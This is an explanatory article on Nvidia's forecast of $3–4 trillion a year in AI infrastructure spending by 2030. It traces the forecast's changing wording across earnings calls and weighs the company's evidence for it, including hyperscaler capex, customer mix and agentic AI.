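# Jensen Huang's forecast of $3–4 trillion a year in data center spending by 2030

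## Data center spending and Nvidia's place in it

Nvidia is an American company that designs the chips and systems on which much of the world's artificial intelligence runs. It forecasts that the world will spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year on AI infrastructure by the end of the decade. Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, defended that forecast to investors in February 2026. AI infrastructure is Nvidia's usual term for the chips, systems, buildings and power used to train and run AI. The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, companies that run data centers at the largest scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), those four expected in October 2026 to spend a combined $720–740 billion that year on capital expenditure, which is only part of their total spending.

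### What the money buys

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on assets that last for years, such as buildings, servers and power equipment. Running costs, such as electricity, wages and repairs, cover things the company uses up more or less as it pays for them. A company subtracts its electricity bill from that year's profit in full, but it spreads the price of a server over the server's expected life, subtracting part of it each year as depreciation. So a company that buys $6 billion of servers with a six-year life pays $6 billion in cash at the start, while its profit falls by only $1 billion a year. Investors therefore also watch free cash flow, the cash from a company's operations minus its capex, which falls by the full $6 billion when the company pays for the servers.

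A company's capex can include more than data centers. Amazon's capex was $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $51.1 billion went to AWS, its cloud computing business; Amazon also builds warehouses. Leases make the totals even less clear. Fitzgerald includes Amazon's finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. Meta will own only 20% of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald is unsure whether even Meta's 20% will appear in its reported capex.

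Alphabet, Google's parent company, gives the clearest breakdown of data center spending. Its capex in the third quarter of 2026 was $51.4 billion, the vast majority of it for "technical infrastructure". Alphabet's finance chief has defined this as the company's own TPU chips, chips from Nvidia, networking equipment, and data centers that Alphabet mostly builds and sometimes leases. About 65% of the technical infrastructure spending went to servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of about six years. The other 35% went to data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

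Spread evenly over those lives, the 65 cents of equipment costs Alphabet about 11 cents a year in depreciation, and the 35 cents of data center costs between one and five cents. A building can outlast several generations of machines, so a company has to keep buying machines just to maintain its computing capacity. Six years is an accounting estimate, and machines can last longer. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said on the company's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that much of its six-year-old Ampere line was still sold out in the cloud in February 2026.

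Outsiders can only estimate how much of the hyperscalers' capex goes to Nvidia. Nvidia's sales to public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies were $60.1 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's regulatory filing. That is about 29% of the little over $210 billion that the four big hyperscalers spent on capex in the calendar quarter that ended a few weeks earlier. The true share for those four is probably lower, because Nvidia's category includes other companies and its quarter ended later, when sales were higher. The rest goes to construction, power equipment, memory, servers, and rival chips such as Alphabet's own.

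Nvidia keeps an unusually large share of its revenue as profit. In the October quarter, it had revenue of $115.8 billion. Making its products cost about 25 cents of each dollar, and research, sales and administration cost another eight, leaving an operating profit of 67 cents.

### What Nvidia sells

Nvidia's core product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw video game images, but the same kind of arithmetic also suits AI. Ordinary computers rely on a central processing unit, or CPU, which is better at doing varied tasks one after another. Nvidia now makes both, along with the switches and cables that let thousands of chips work as one machine. On Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in May, Kress said the quarter's data center revenue was $60 billion from computing and $15 billion from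 networking.

Customers increasingly buy complete systems from Nvidia. Its newest, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack of 72 GPUs with their CPUs and networking, and it began shipping in the autumn of 2026. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, points out that a cloud company buying complete systems now has to consider memory, cooling, the power each rack draws and the share of time the machines are busy, as well as the speed of the chip. Nvidia also receives some of the data center spending that once went to other equipment makers. It calls a data center full of these systems an "AI factory", which produces tokens.

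A token is a small unit of text or other data that an AI model reads or produces. In English, it is often a short word or part of a longer one. AI companies commonly charge for their services by the token, much as a utility charges for electricity by the kilowatt-hour.

Training is the process of making a model. Computers process enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. A developer pays for training before the model brings in any revenue, and pays again for each new model.

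Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Every question to a chatbot requires inference, so costs rise with use, and so does income if users pay. Blackwood notes that Nvidia does not report revenue from training and inference separately. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from Nvidia's accounts how much of the demand comes from people using AI and how much from developers building the next model, which makes the forecast harder to judge.

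Agentic AI uses tools such as web browsers and programming software to carry out multi-step tasks. On Nvidia's May call, Huang explained that a program around the model, called the harness, runs on CPUs and handles memory and tools, while the model does its "thinking" on GPUs. An agent can also start sub-agents, each of which needs its own inference. One request can therefore use far more tokens than a single answer would, which is much of the reason Nvidia is optimistic about demand.

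### Who buys

Hyperscalers buy machines to run their own services, such as search, advertising and content recommendations, and to rent computing to other companies, which has long been a main business for all of them except Meta. Some of their customers are AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose demand is easy to miss in the accounts because they get so much of their capacity through other companies. Anthropic, for example, gets Nvidia capacity through Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds and through CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI computing, so one developer's growth can raise the capex of several companies at once.

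CoreWeave and its competitor Nebius are specialist AI clouds, or "neoclouds". Governments also buy equipment or sponsor national projects, which is known as sovereign AI. Sovereign AI brought Nvidia over $30 billion in fiscal 2026, roughly 15% of its data center revenue, mostly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. Other buyers are ordinary enterprises, from banks to chip plants, that want machines on their own premises for speed, secrecy or regulatory reasons. Huang contrasted the "five or six" hyperscalers with some 250,000 other companies, but those are companies Nvidia hopes to reach, and most have not yet built such systems.

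Since May 2026 Nvidia has sorted its data center customers into two groups. Hyperscale consists of the public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies. ACIE, short for AI clouds, industrial and enterprise, covers everyone else, including neoclouds and sovereign projects. ACIE brought in $47.5 billion in the October quarter.

Investors in start-ups provide part of the money behind these purchases. Kress said in August that venture capital funding for AI had passed $400 billion in the first half of 2026 and that roughly 70% of such funding is spent on computing (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from...*). If both numbers are right, start-ups raised about $280 billion for computing in six months, most of which they will spend with cloud companies that buy from Nvidia.

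### Nvidia's calendar and its earnings calls

Nvidia's fiscal year ends on the last Sunday of January and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 is roughly calendar 2026. The "Q4 2026" call, for example, took place on February 25, 2026 and covered the three months to late January. Some fiscal years include an extra week to keep the year-end on the last Sunday of January, and fiscal 2027 has one in its last quarter. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for that quarter, 12% more than in the quarter before, but because the quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, revenue per week would rise by only about 4%.

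Each quarter, Nvidia publishes its results and then holds an earnings call, a conference call open to the public. In February, as usual, the head of investor relations read a warning, Kress presented the results and the outlook for the next quarter, Huang added some remarks, and then analysts from banks and research firms asked questions. Executives prepare their opening remarks but improvise most of their answers, and the two sometimes differ. In her prepared remarks in May, Kress said that analysts expected hyperscale capex to exceed $1 trillion in 2027. Answering a question soon afterwards, Huang said the hyperscalers were "at $1 trillion this year".

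Nvidia opened its February call by warning that forward-looking statements, meaning anything said about the future, carry significant risks, that results may differ materially, and that the company has no duty to update the statements unless the law requires it. Forecasts made on a call are therefore not promises or records of customer orders.

In February Nvidia forecast revenue of $78 billion for the following quarter, give or take 2%, and took in $81.6 billion. In May it forecast $91 billion and took in $96.2 billion. The company evidently predicts its near-term sales well and tends to guess low. But that record is little help in judging a forecast for 2030, because spending that year depends on budgets Nvidia's customers have not yet drawn up.

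### Why investors care about the total

Nvidia's revenue is roughly global data center spending multiplied by Nvidia's share of it. The company can raise its share by supplying more of each rack or winning orders away from rivals. But data centers brought in 93% of its sales in the October quarter, so it has no other business large enough to offset a fall in total spending.

A few buyers also account for much of that total. Kress said on Nvidia's February call that the top five cloud providers and hyperscalers supplied "little over 50%" of data center revenue, and that analysts expected their combined capex for 2026 to approach $700 billion. At that share, if the five had bought one-fifth less, Nvidia's data center revenue would have fallen by about a tenth. In the first question on the call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked whether the customers could keep raising their capex when several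 had less cash to spare, and whether Nvidia could grow if they did not. Gerut (2026) also reported in *What AI bubble?* that analysts pressed Huang on whether the big cloud companies could keep up their pace of spending.

Nvidia has responded that its customers are becoming more varied, but its tables only partly support this. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia moved a company it did not name from ACIE to Hyperscale because that company's business model had changed, and it revised the earlier quarters to match. The shares below are calculated from the table Nvidia published in May, the revised table, and the October results.

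| Fiscal quarter | Approximate months | Data center revenue | Hyperscale share, May table | Hyperscale share, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | Feb–Apr 2025 | $39.1 billion | 45% | 57% |
| Q2 2026 | May–Jul 2025 | $41.1 billion | 58% | 59% |
| Q3 2026 | Aug–Oct 2025 | $51.2 billion | 59% | 69% |
| Q4 2026 | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | $62.3 billion | 54% | 68% |
| Q1 2027 | Feb–Apr 2026 | $75.2 billion | 50% | 57% |
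| Q2 2027 | May–Jul 2026 | $89.0 billion | n/a | 55% |
| Q3 2027 | Aug–Oct 2026 | $107.6 billion | n/a | 56% |

On the revised figures, the hyperscale share fell during 2026 from about two-thirds to a little over half. But reclassifying a single company changed the share for the quarter to January 2026 by 13 percentage points, or $8.4 billion. Kress's August forecast that the other buyers would make up "roughly half" of the business was somewhat high, as their share was 45% in the quarter she was reporting and 44% in the next.

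The two groups' spending is also linked. Microsoft lowered its expected 2026 capex by $5 billion in October because third parties were late delivering capacity, which means that a hyperscaler's budget pays for data centers that other companies provide. If the hyperscalers cut back, some of the sales that Nvidia books under ACIE could also fall.

### An interested party

Nvidia has good reason to study total data center spending, and its view is worth considering because it sells to nearly every large buyer and discusses their plans with them long before the spending appears in anyone's accounts. But Nvidia also gains if people believe the forecast. That belief gives cloud companies a reason to order early, since they expect their competitors to keep building. It also gives memory makers a reason to add factories and lenders a reason to accept the chips as collateral. Nvidia's share price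 depends on the same expectations.

Nvidia also invests in the market itself. It announced a $10 billion investment in Anthropic in the quarter to January 2026, and Kress told investors in May that Nvidia was making strategic investments in its supply chain and in the businesses that bring its products to market. When Nvidia funds a company that then rents or buys Nvidia systems, it helps create some of the demand it is forecasting.

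Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. At Nvidia's current margins, goods that cost $390 billion to make would sell for well over $1 trillion, but if customers stopped ordering, the company would still owe its suppliers. A commitment of that size suggests that Nvidia believes what it tells investors about the next few years, and it makes the company more dependent on its customers believing it too.

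## What Nvidia forecast, and in what words

Nvidia's executives have worded the forecast differently almost every time. In August 2025, it was unclear whether $3–4 trillion meant one year's spending or a five-year total. The most familiar version, "$3 trillion to $4 trillion of data center CapEx by 2030", came from an analyst's question to Huang, who did not repeat it in his answer.

| Date | Speaker | What the amount measures | By when | Yearly? | Spending cited on the same call |
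|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Huang | $1 trillion of data center spending | 2028 | Yes | n/a |
| August 27, 2025 | Kress | $3–4 trillion of "AI infrastructure spend" | End of the decade | Unclear | $600 billion in 2025, clouds and enterprises |
| August 27, 2025 | Huang, three times | $3–4 trillion "opportunity" or "build out" | Next five years, or through the end of the decade | Unclear | $600 billion a year, top four hyperscalers |
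| November 19, 2025 | Kress | $3–4 trillion of "AI infrastructure build" | End of the decade | Yes | About $600 billion in 2026, top cloud companies and hyperscalers |
| February 25, 2026 | Jim Schneider, Goldman Sachs | $3–4 trillion of "data center CapEx" | 2030 | Unclear | Nearly $700 billion in 2026, top five |
| May 20, 2026 | Kress | $3–4 trillion of "AI infrastructure spending" | End of the decade | Yes | Over $1 trillion in 2027, hyperscalers |

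### The earlier forecast of $1 trillion

In March 2025 Huang forecast that data center spending would reach $1 trillion a year by 2028. The larger number may not measure the same thing. On the August call, recorded in Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Ben Reitzes of the research firm Melius told Huang that he believed the $1 trillion had covered only computing equipment. He asked whether $3–4 trillion for everything would therefore mean more than $2 trillion for computing. (The transcript has "billion" in both places where Reitzes must have meant trillion.)

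Huang did not say yes or no, but described the budget of a data center with a capacity of one gigawatt (one billion watts). He said it would cost $50–60 billion, of which about $35 billion would go to Nvidia. If spending worldwide divided the same way, $3–4 trillion would include roughly $1.8–2.8 trillion of the kind of equipment Nvidia sells, so Reitzes's guess was reasonable. But if Reitzes was also right about the $1 trillion, the two forecasts are not directly comparable, because the $1 trillion covers only computers and the $3–4 trillion also covers buildings, cooling and power equipment.

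The older forecast has held up well so far. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), Kress said the top five hyperscalers were expected to spend $1.3 trillion on capex in 2027. That would take five companies past $1 trillion in annual spending before Huang's date, although not all of their capex goes to data centers.

### August 2025: one year or five?

Kress introduced the $3–4 trillion figure in her prepared remarks on August 27, 2025. By the end of the decade, she said, Nvidia expected "AI infrastructure spend" of $3–4 trillion. Later in the call, when CJ Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald asked about growth, Huang described "effectively a $3 trillion to $4 trillion AI infrastructure opportunity" that Nvidia would grow into over five years. He told Reitzes that "$3 trillion to $4 trillion is fairly sensible for the next five years." In his closing remarks, he spoke of "the $3 trillion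 to $4 trillion global AI factory build out", this time through the end of the decade.

Neither of them said "annual" or "a year" in any of these four statements. Huang spoke of a build-out that runs through the end of the decade, which most naturally means the total of everything built by then. A listener could reasonably have concluded that the world would spend $3–4 trillion in all between 2025 and 2030.

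Huang's other figures suggest that he meant $3–4 trillion a year rather than a five-year total. He told Reitzes that the top four hyperscalers were already spending $600 billion a year. Five years at that level would total $3 trillion, and growth of about 10% a year would be enough to bring the total to $4 trillion. But on the same call Huang said he would expect the Chinese market to grow by about 50% a year, as the rest of the world's AI market was doing. Spending that started at $600 billion in 2025 and grew at that rate would reach $3.0 trillion in 2029 and $4.6 trillion in 2030, so $3–4 trillion is about what his growth rate implies for a single year near the end of the decade. A five-year total of $3–4 trillion would imply near stagnation, which would be hard to reconcile with that growth rate or with his announcement of a new industrial revolution at the end of the call.

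Reitzes also seems to have understood the figure as yearly, since he compared it with the old yearly forecast, and Huang did not correct him.

Kress and Huang disagreed about what the forecast's starting figure of $600 billion covered. Kress said that companies "from the cloud to enterprises" would invest that much in 2025. Huang attributed the whole amount to the top four hyperscalers, with spending by enterprises and other cloud companies on top. Kress was probably closer. In November she reported that analysts expected the top cloud companies and hyperscalers to spend roughly $600 billion in 2026, over $200 billion more than they had estimated at the start of the year, so four of those companies can hardly have spent that much in 2025.

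### November 2025: the word "annual"

Three months later, in Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress specified that the figure was annual. She put the "annual AI infrastructure build" at $3–4 trillion by the end of the decade, and said Nvidia would be the best supplier for it. She used the words "we estimate", so the figure is Nvidia's own and not an outside research firm's. The same day, Fortune (2025) reported it as annual spending across the industry.

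Kress did not present this as a correction or say whether the company had meant the same thing in August. Reading the August statements as also being about yearly spending is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one.

Annual and cumulative sums are easy to confuse here. Immediately before citing the $3–4 trillion a year, Kress told investors that Nvidia could see half a trillion dollars of cumulative revenue from its Blackwell and Rubin generations of chips between the start of 2025 and the end of 2026. Ten months of that period had already passed, but Fortune described the figure as $500 billion over the next 14 months. When Joe Moore of Morgan Stanley asked on the call whether about $150 billion had already shipped, leaving some $350 billion for the next 14 months, Kress said that was correct.

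Later on the call, Arya, the Bank of America analyst, asked how much of the spending would depend on vendor financing, meaning money from suppliers such as Nvidia. He described the amount as spending on "Data Center by 2030", though Kress had said neither "data center" nor "2030". Huang replied that financing was up to the customers and did not correct Arya's wording.

### The call of February 25, 2026

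In February, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $68.13 billion, up 73% from a year earlier and about $2 billion more than Wall Street had expected, and a net profit of nearly $43 billion, up 94% (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Kress said data center revenue for the full fiscal year was $194 billion, nearly 13 times its level in fiscal 2023, when ChatGPT appeared.

Kress did not mention the $3–4 trillion figure in her prepared remarks. She referred to the company's "long-term opportunity" and said that sovereign AI should grow at least as fast as the AI infrastructure market, but gave no number for either. Huang's opening remarks were short and covered Nvidia's partnerships with AI developers.

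Twelve analysts then asked questions. Arya went first and asked whether customers could keep raising their capex. Huang replied that software used to run on a modest number of computers, "call it $300 billion or $400 billion worth of CapEx each year", and that this money had now gone into AI. His estimate later caused confusion. The next ten analysts asked about topics such as networking, custom chips, profit margins, share buybacks and data centers in space, but none mentioned the forecast for 2030.

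Schneider, who asked the last question, reminded Huang of the "potential" for $3–4 trillion of data center capex by 2030 and said growth might have to speed up to reach it. He asked which uses of AI would drive that growth, and suggested agentic AI and physical AI, which is Nvidia's term for AI in robots, vehicles and factories. Then he asked, "do you still feel good about that $3 trillion to $4 trillion envelope?"

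In an answer of about a thousand words, Huang did not mention $3 trillion, $4 trillion or 2030, or plainly say yes. He began by saying that the world "was investing about $300 billion to $400 billion a year" in the past in what he called classical computing. He argued that AI needs a thousand times as much computation, so the world would invest to produce tokens as long as people continued to see value in them. He put the capacity needed at "a lot more than $700 billion". He spent most of the rest of his answer arguing that tokens bring in revenue. He addressed Schneider's question about uses only at the end, saying that agentic AI was the current wave and physical AI would be the next.

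Nvidia's transcript contains the $3–4 trillion figure only in Schneider's question, where he gives it twice. It is still fair to say that Huang defended the forecast, because Schneider had given him an easy opportunity to lower it or delay it by a few years, and everything Huang said pointed toward more spending. But he committed himself to much less than Schneider had asked about. Huang did not say how far above $700 billion spending would go, or when, and $3–4 trillion is four to six times that amount.

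The usual short statement of the forecast, $3–4 trillion a year in data center spending by 2030, therefore combines wording from different people. The yearly part comes from Kress in November 2025, and "data center CapEx by 2030" is Schneider's phrase, much like the one Arya had used before him. Neither Kress nor Huang used exactly those words on these calls, although "AI infrastructure" by the end of the decade is close.

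### How past spending became "today's"

On the February call, Huang estimated that the world used to spend $300–400 billion a year on ordinary, non-AI computing. A common summary wrongly presents this as data center spending in 2026 and says Huang expects it to grow to $3–4 trillion by 2030. Only Schneider gave the higher figure on that call.

Schneider asked about $3–4 trillion, and Huang talked about $300–400 billion. Because the first range is exactly ten times the second, a reader who sees only a few lines of the exchange could easily take $300–400 billion as the start of the forecast and $3–4 trillion as its end.

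Yet on the same call, Kress had given a much higher figure for current spending, the nearly $700 billion that analysts expected the top five buyers to spend in 2026. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech companies are spending an unprecedented $700 billion this year*, got the figure right within hours. Even $700 billion is only an approximate base, because it excludes all other buyers and includes some spending on things other than data centers.

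The error makes Nvidia's forecast look considerably bolder than it is. Spending would have to grow tenfold from $300–400 billion, but only four- to sixfold from $700 billion. The increase is smaller still if the base includes all the other companies and governments building data centers.

Some of the $300–400 billion is also already included in the $700 billion, so adding the two would not show that the world was spending more than $1 trillion in February. Huang told Arya that the old computing budget had "now gone into AI". He made a similar point in November 2025, saying that companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on cloud computing for non-AI software, and that many of these programs were moving from CPUs to Nvidia's GPUs.

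### From May to December 2026

Kress gave the firmest version of the forecast on May 20, 2026, when she said AI infrastructure spending was "on track to reach $3 trillion to $4 trillion annually" by the end of the decade. She based this on analysts' forecast of trillion-dollar hyperscale capex in 2027 and on the spread of agentic AI across industries. The word "annually" rules out reading the figure as a cumulative total. Huang had called the spending an opportunity in August 2025, and Kress had called it an estimate that November.

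Nobody mentioned the $3–4 trillion figure on the August 26, 2026 call. Nvidia instead forecast its own revenue a full year ahead, which Huang said it had never done before. Schneider was again among the analysts, but this time he asked which shortages were limiting Nvidia. The company does not appear to have backed away from the $3–4 trillion forecast, since Kress and Huang were more confident about demand than they had been in May, and both said that Nvidia could not make enough to meet it.

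The investment website The Motley Fool reported that Huang reaffirmed the forecast in September and again in October. Nvidia had announced two public appearances for him in those months, a talk at a Goldman Sachs technology conference in San Francisco on September 10 and a keynote at GTC Berlin, an Nvidia event, on October 21. He may have repeated the figure at these events, but this is unconfirmed. The Motley Fool's reports are weaker evidence than the official transcripts, particularly because secondhand accounts have often garbled the February exchange.

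Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, and Kress became interim chief executive. She led the results call on November 17, which Kerravala (2026) covered for SiliconANGLE in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. Euronews published *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang's return as CEO* (2026) the next morning. Five days later, Nvidia reinstated Huang. NPR covered the episode in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

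The main subjects of the November call included demand for AI infrastructure, Nvidia's growing supply commitments, its expected growth in fiscal 2028 and the change of leadership, according to AlphaSense's summary, *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*. Cloud companies' backlog, the contracted business they have not yet delivered, had reached $2.5 trillion. Kress had put it at more than $2 trillion in August.

Kress's statement in May is the latest version of the forecast confirmed by an official transcript. It is unconfirmed whether she repeated the $3–4 trillion figure on November 17, or whether Huang has repeated it since his return on November 23, but neither is known to have withdrawn it. There was little reason to expect Nvidia to drop the forecast when Huang left, because Kress had given both of the versions that explicitly described the figure as yearly.

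### What Nvidia has left undefined

"The end of the decade" could mean 2029 or 2030. In August 2025 Huang put the end of the decade five years away, which gives 2030, and Arya and Schneider both said 2030. But many people would say that the 2020s end in December 2029, and Nvidia's fiscal 2030 will fall almost entirely in calendar 2029. The difference is large when spending grows quickly. If spending were growing by 40% a year and reached $3.5 trillion in 2030, it would have been $2.5 trillion in 2029, below the forecast's $3 trillion minimum.

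Nvidia has also not said whether it means a full year's total or the annual rate of spending at the end of the period. Companies often calculate an annual rate by multiplying a quarter's sales by four. If spending grew 40% a year, the annual rate in the last quarter would be about 13% higher than that year's total, a difference that could decide whether spending reaches the bottom of the range.

The figure is almost certainly global. Huang used the word "global" once, in August 2025. On the same call he said that the United States had about 60% of the world's computing capacity, and that he expected AI spending elsewhere to become more proportionate to the size of each economy. Nvidia has not said whether the $3–4 trillion includes spending by Chinese companies. It leaves sales of data center computing products to China out of its own revenue outlook, but Chinese companies can build data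 centers with Chinese chips.

It is also unclear how much ordinary computing the total includes. Nvidia refers to AI infrastructure, while Arya and Schneider referred to data centers, which also hold many machines unrelated to AI. The difference between the two may be shrinking. Kress said in both November 2025 and February 2026 that roughly half of Nvidia's long-term opportunity would come from work that hyperscalers already do, such as search and advertising, as it moves to GPUs and newer AI methods. By that reasoning, replacing a server that selects advertisements with an Nvidia system would count as part of the AI build-out. Some ordinary servers and storage would still fall outside AI infrastructure, and Nvidia has not said how much it expects the world to spend on them.

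It is harder to tell how much spending on power the forecast covers. It presumably includes the transformers and backup generators at a data center, since the owner has to build them. But a new power station or transmission line may belong to a utility, and could also serve homes and factories. In May 2026 Kress listed energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications as separate layers of the AI industry. Her list doesn't settle whether "AI infrastructure" includes power stations, because it also separates chips from infrastructure, and Nvidia plainly counts chips. An outside forecaster who includes power stations could therefore reach a larger total than Nvidia while expecting the same number of data centers.

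Finally, Nvidia has not said whether its forecast allows for rising prices. In August 2026 Huang put the cost of a gigawatt of data center at about $60 billion, up from perhaps $30 billion five years earlier. Much of that increase pays for far more computing power in the same space, but some of it comes from higher component prices. Kress said on the same call that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in the coming year, and that Nvidia was raising its own prices too. If prices kept rising, spending could reach $3 trillion with fewer new machines than Nvidia had in mind when it first gave the number.

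## Nvidia's case for the forecast

Nvidia's case rests mainly on an argument about how software is changing. Huang gave the fullest version in his answer to Schneider in February 2026, and he and Kress have added to it on other calls. In outline:

1. People used to prepare software and content in advance, and computers mostly retrieved it. AI generates it on demand.
2. Generating it takes about a thousand times as much computation.
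3. Every company depends on software, and all software will come to depend on AI, so every company will need this computation.
4. The computation produces tokens, which customers pay for, so a company with more computing capacity earns more.
5. Companies will therefore keep adding capacity, well beyond what the largest buyers' $700 billion for 2026 would pay for.

### From stored answers to generated ones

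On Nvidia's February call, Huang compared older software to a DVD player. A studio makes a film once, and each playback takes very little computation. A chatbot computes each answer afresh, running through much of the model's arithmetic for every token it writes. This lets the answer take account of who is asking, what they want and what has just happened.

The contrast is slightly oversimplified. Search engines and advertising systems have always done some computation when a request arrives, to choose among stored pages or advertisements. Plenty of software also doesn't need to generate anything, such as a payroll program that already adds up salaries correctly and will not improve with a thousand times as much computation.

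Huang did not explain how he got "a thousand times" or which tasks he was comparing. The figure is best read as an order of magnitude. In August he gave a narrower estimate, that an AI agent needs 15 to 100 times as much computation as a model a person uses directly, depending on the problem.

On Nvidia's November 2025 call, Kress had given another reason for rising demand. Developers can improve a model by using more computation at three stages: pre-training, when the model learns from a very large amount of data; post-training, when it is trained in particular skills; and inference, when it can work longer on an answer. She described a cycle in which better models attract more users, whose payments fund more computation and better models. On this view, demand grows even if people give AI the same number of tasks, because developers keep increasing the computation used for each one.

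### "Compute equals revenues"

When Arya asked in February whether the cloud companies could afford to keep raising their capex, Huang replied that he was confident their cash flow would grow. He said a company needs computing capacity to produce tokens, and needs tokens to increase its revenue. He summarized this as "compute equals revenues" and repeated it in several later answers.

He then extended the argument to electricity. Each data center has a fixed supply of power, so its output depends on how many tokens its machines produce per watt. If a 100-megawatt data center can sell every token it makes, installing machines that produce 30 times as many tokens per watt would raise its income thirtyfold, provided the price of a token stays the same. The owner would therefore pay much more for such machines.

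Nvidia's prices have risen accordingly. On Nvidia's August 2026 call, Kress put the company's potential revenue per gigawatt of data center at $18 billion with its Hopper chips, $25 billion with the next generation, Blackwell, and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Huang guessed that a gigawatt of general-purpose computers used to cost $3–5 billion. If those figures are about right, replacing the old machines with Vera Rubin systems would multiply equipment spending by eight to 13 without adding any power capacity. That is close to the roughly tenfold increase from Huang's $300–400 billion for classical computing to the $3–4 trillion forecast. Total spending would rise by a smaller multiple, since the cost of buildings and cooling would not increase as much as the cost of the machines.

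This is probably the best part of Nvidia's case, but the example of the 100-megawatt data center works only if the price of a token stays the same. An owner who upgrades before everyone else can expect that, but if all owners upgrade, the supply of tokens rises thirtyfold and the price will fall unless customers want far more of them. "Compute equals revenues" is therefore a fair description of a company that is turning customers away, but it is much less certain to hold for a whole industry over several years.

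Nvidia's argument also fits some kinds of computing better than others. Training earns nothing until the model is finished. Meta uses much of its computing to choose posts and advertisements, so its income depends on what advertisers pay rather than on the number of tokens. Huang mostly cited the sales growth of AI developers, such as Anthropic's roughly tenfold rise in a year, as evidence that people will keep valuing tokens.

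### Where Nvidia expects the demand to come from

Nvidia describes the oldest source of demand as a move from general-purpose processors (CPUs) to accelerated computing, in which GPUs do the heaviest calculations. For decades, programs ran faster each time chipmakers put more transistors on a CPU, a trend known as Moore's law. As that trend slows, companies that want faster data processing or engineering simulations have more reason to rewrite their software for GPUs. In November 2025, Huang listed the move to accelerated computing as the first of three "platform shifts".

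Moving work from CPUs to GPUs raises Nvidia's sales more than it raises total spending. A company that replaces a room of CPU servers with a few GPU racks buys from a different supplier, and it may spend less overall if the racks are more efficient. Its spending grows only if it finds more work for the new machines.

Huang's second shift is from older machine learning to generative AI in existing products, such as search ranking, content recommendations and ad targeting. These systems already earn large sums, so even a small improvement can pay for a lot of equipment, and the hyperscalers do not have to find new customers first.

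If Kress is right that these two shifts will supply roughly half of Nvidia's long-term opportunity, and the same proportion holds for the whole $3–4 trillion, they would account for $1.5–2 trillion a year. That is five times what Huang says the world used to spend on classical computing, for largely the same work of finding pages, ranking posts and placing advertisements. Better results could justify some of the increase, but a fivefold rise is a lot to expect from businesses whose income depends on advertising budgets and people's spare time. Kress may have meant half of Nvidia's own future sales, which would make the amount smaller.

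Agentic AI is the third shift, and the one Huang has emphasized most since the start of 2026. A person using AI stops to read answers and take breaks, but an agent can run for hours and produce hundreds of thousands of tokens. Huang told investors in August that he believed most AI use had become agentic within the previous month. He expects Nvidia, which has roughly 40,000 employees, to have 400,000 or even 4 million agents working continuously, or 10 to 100 per employee. Few companies have as much reason as Nvidia to use computing so freely.

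National AI programs are another source of demand. Nvidia's revenue from them more than tripled in fiscal 2026, to over $30 billion, and in the quarter to July 2026 it was again more than triple the year-earlier level. Kress compares AI infrastructure to electricity and the internet, and expects each country to spend roughly in proportion to the size of its economy. In August she added that governments will give local cloud companies land and power that they would refuse to a foreign hyperscaler. Some of this demand must be additional, because a country that wants its own data centers may duplicate capacity available elsewhere. But national programs can also shift demand between providers, since a French bank that moves its work to a French cloud rents less from an American one.

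The last part of Nvidia's case is physical AI, which includes robots, vehicles and automated factories. Nvidia's revenue from physical AI was a little over $6 billion in fiscal 2026, equal to about 3% of its data center revenue. Kress said she expected robotaxi fleets to grow from thousands of vehicles in 2025 to millions over the following decade, which puts much of the growth after 2030. A self-driving car's onboard computer is also not part of a data center, so only the machines that train and test the driving software clearly belong in the forecast.

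These sources overlap. A government may buy Nvidia systems to run agents, and an advertising company may use agents. Nvidia has given a rough share only for the two shifts in existing hyperscale work, so outsiders cannot calculate the $3–4 trillion by adding up its parts.

### Old chips and better advertisements

Nvidia's most striking evidence of demand is that its six-year-old Ampere chips were still sold out in the cloud in February. Huang said on the same call that rental prices for such chips were rising. In August, Kress said Nvidia's equipment was fully utilized in every cloud the company supplies.

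Old computers normally lose value quickly, and customers would have little reason to rent an Ampere chip if they could easily get something newer. The rising prices are therefore good evidence of a shortage. They also support the six-year life that companies such as Alphabet assume in their accounts. They are weaker evidence for the 2030 forecast, because a shortage can end when suppliers catch up, and owners have less reason to replace chips that stay useful for longer. Nvidia would reply that an owner short of power will eventually want to use the old chips' electricity for better ones.

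Advertising provides the main evidence for generative AI in existing products. Meta trained a large model called GEM to recommend advertisements. In November 2025 Huang said it had raised conversions by over 5% on Instagram and 3% on the Facebook feed in the second quarter of that year. A conversion is an action the advertiser wants, such as a purchase. In February Kress reported a further improvement, a 3.5% increase in ad clicks on Facebook and a gain of more than 1% in conversions on Instagram. (The transcript omits the percent sign and has "conversations", almost certainly by mistake.)

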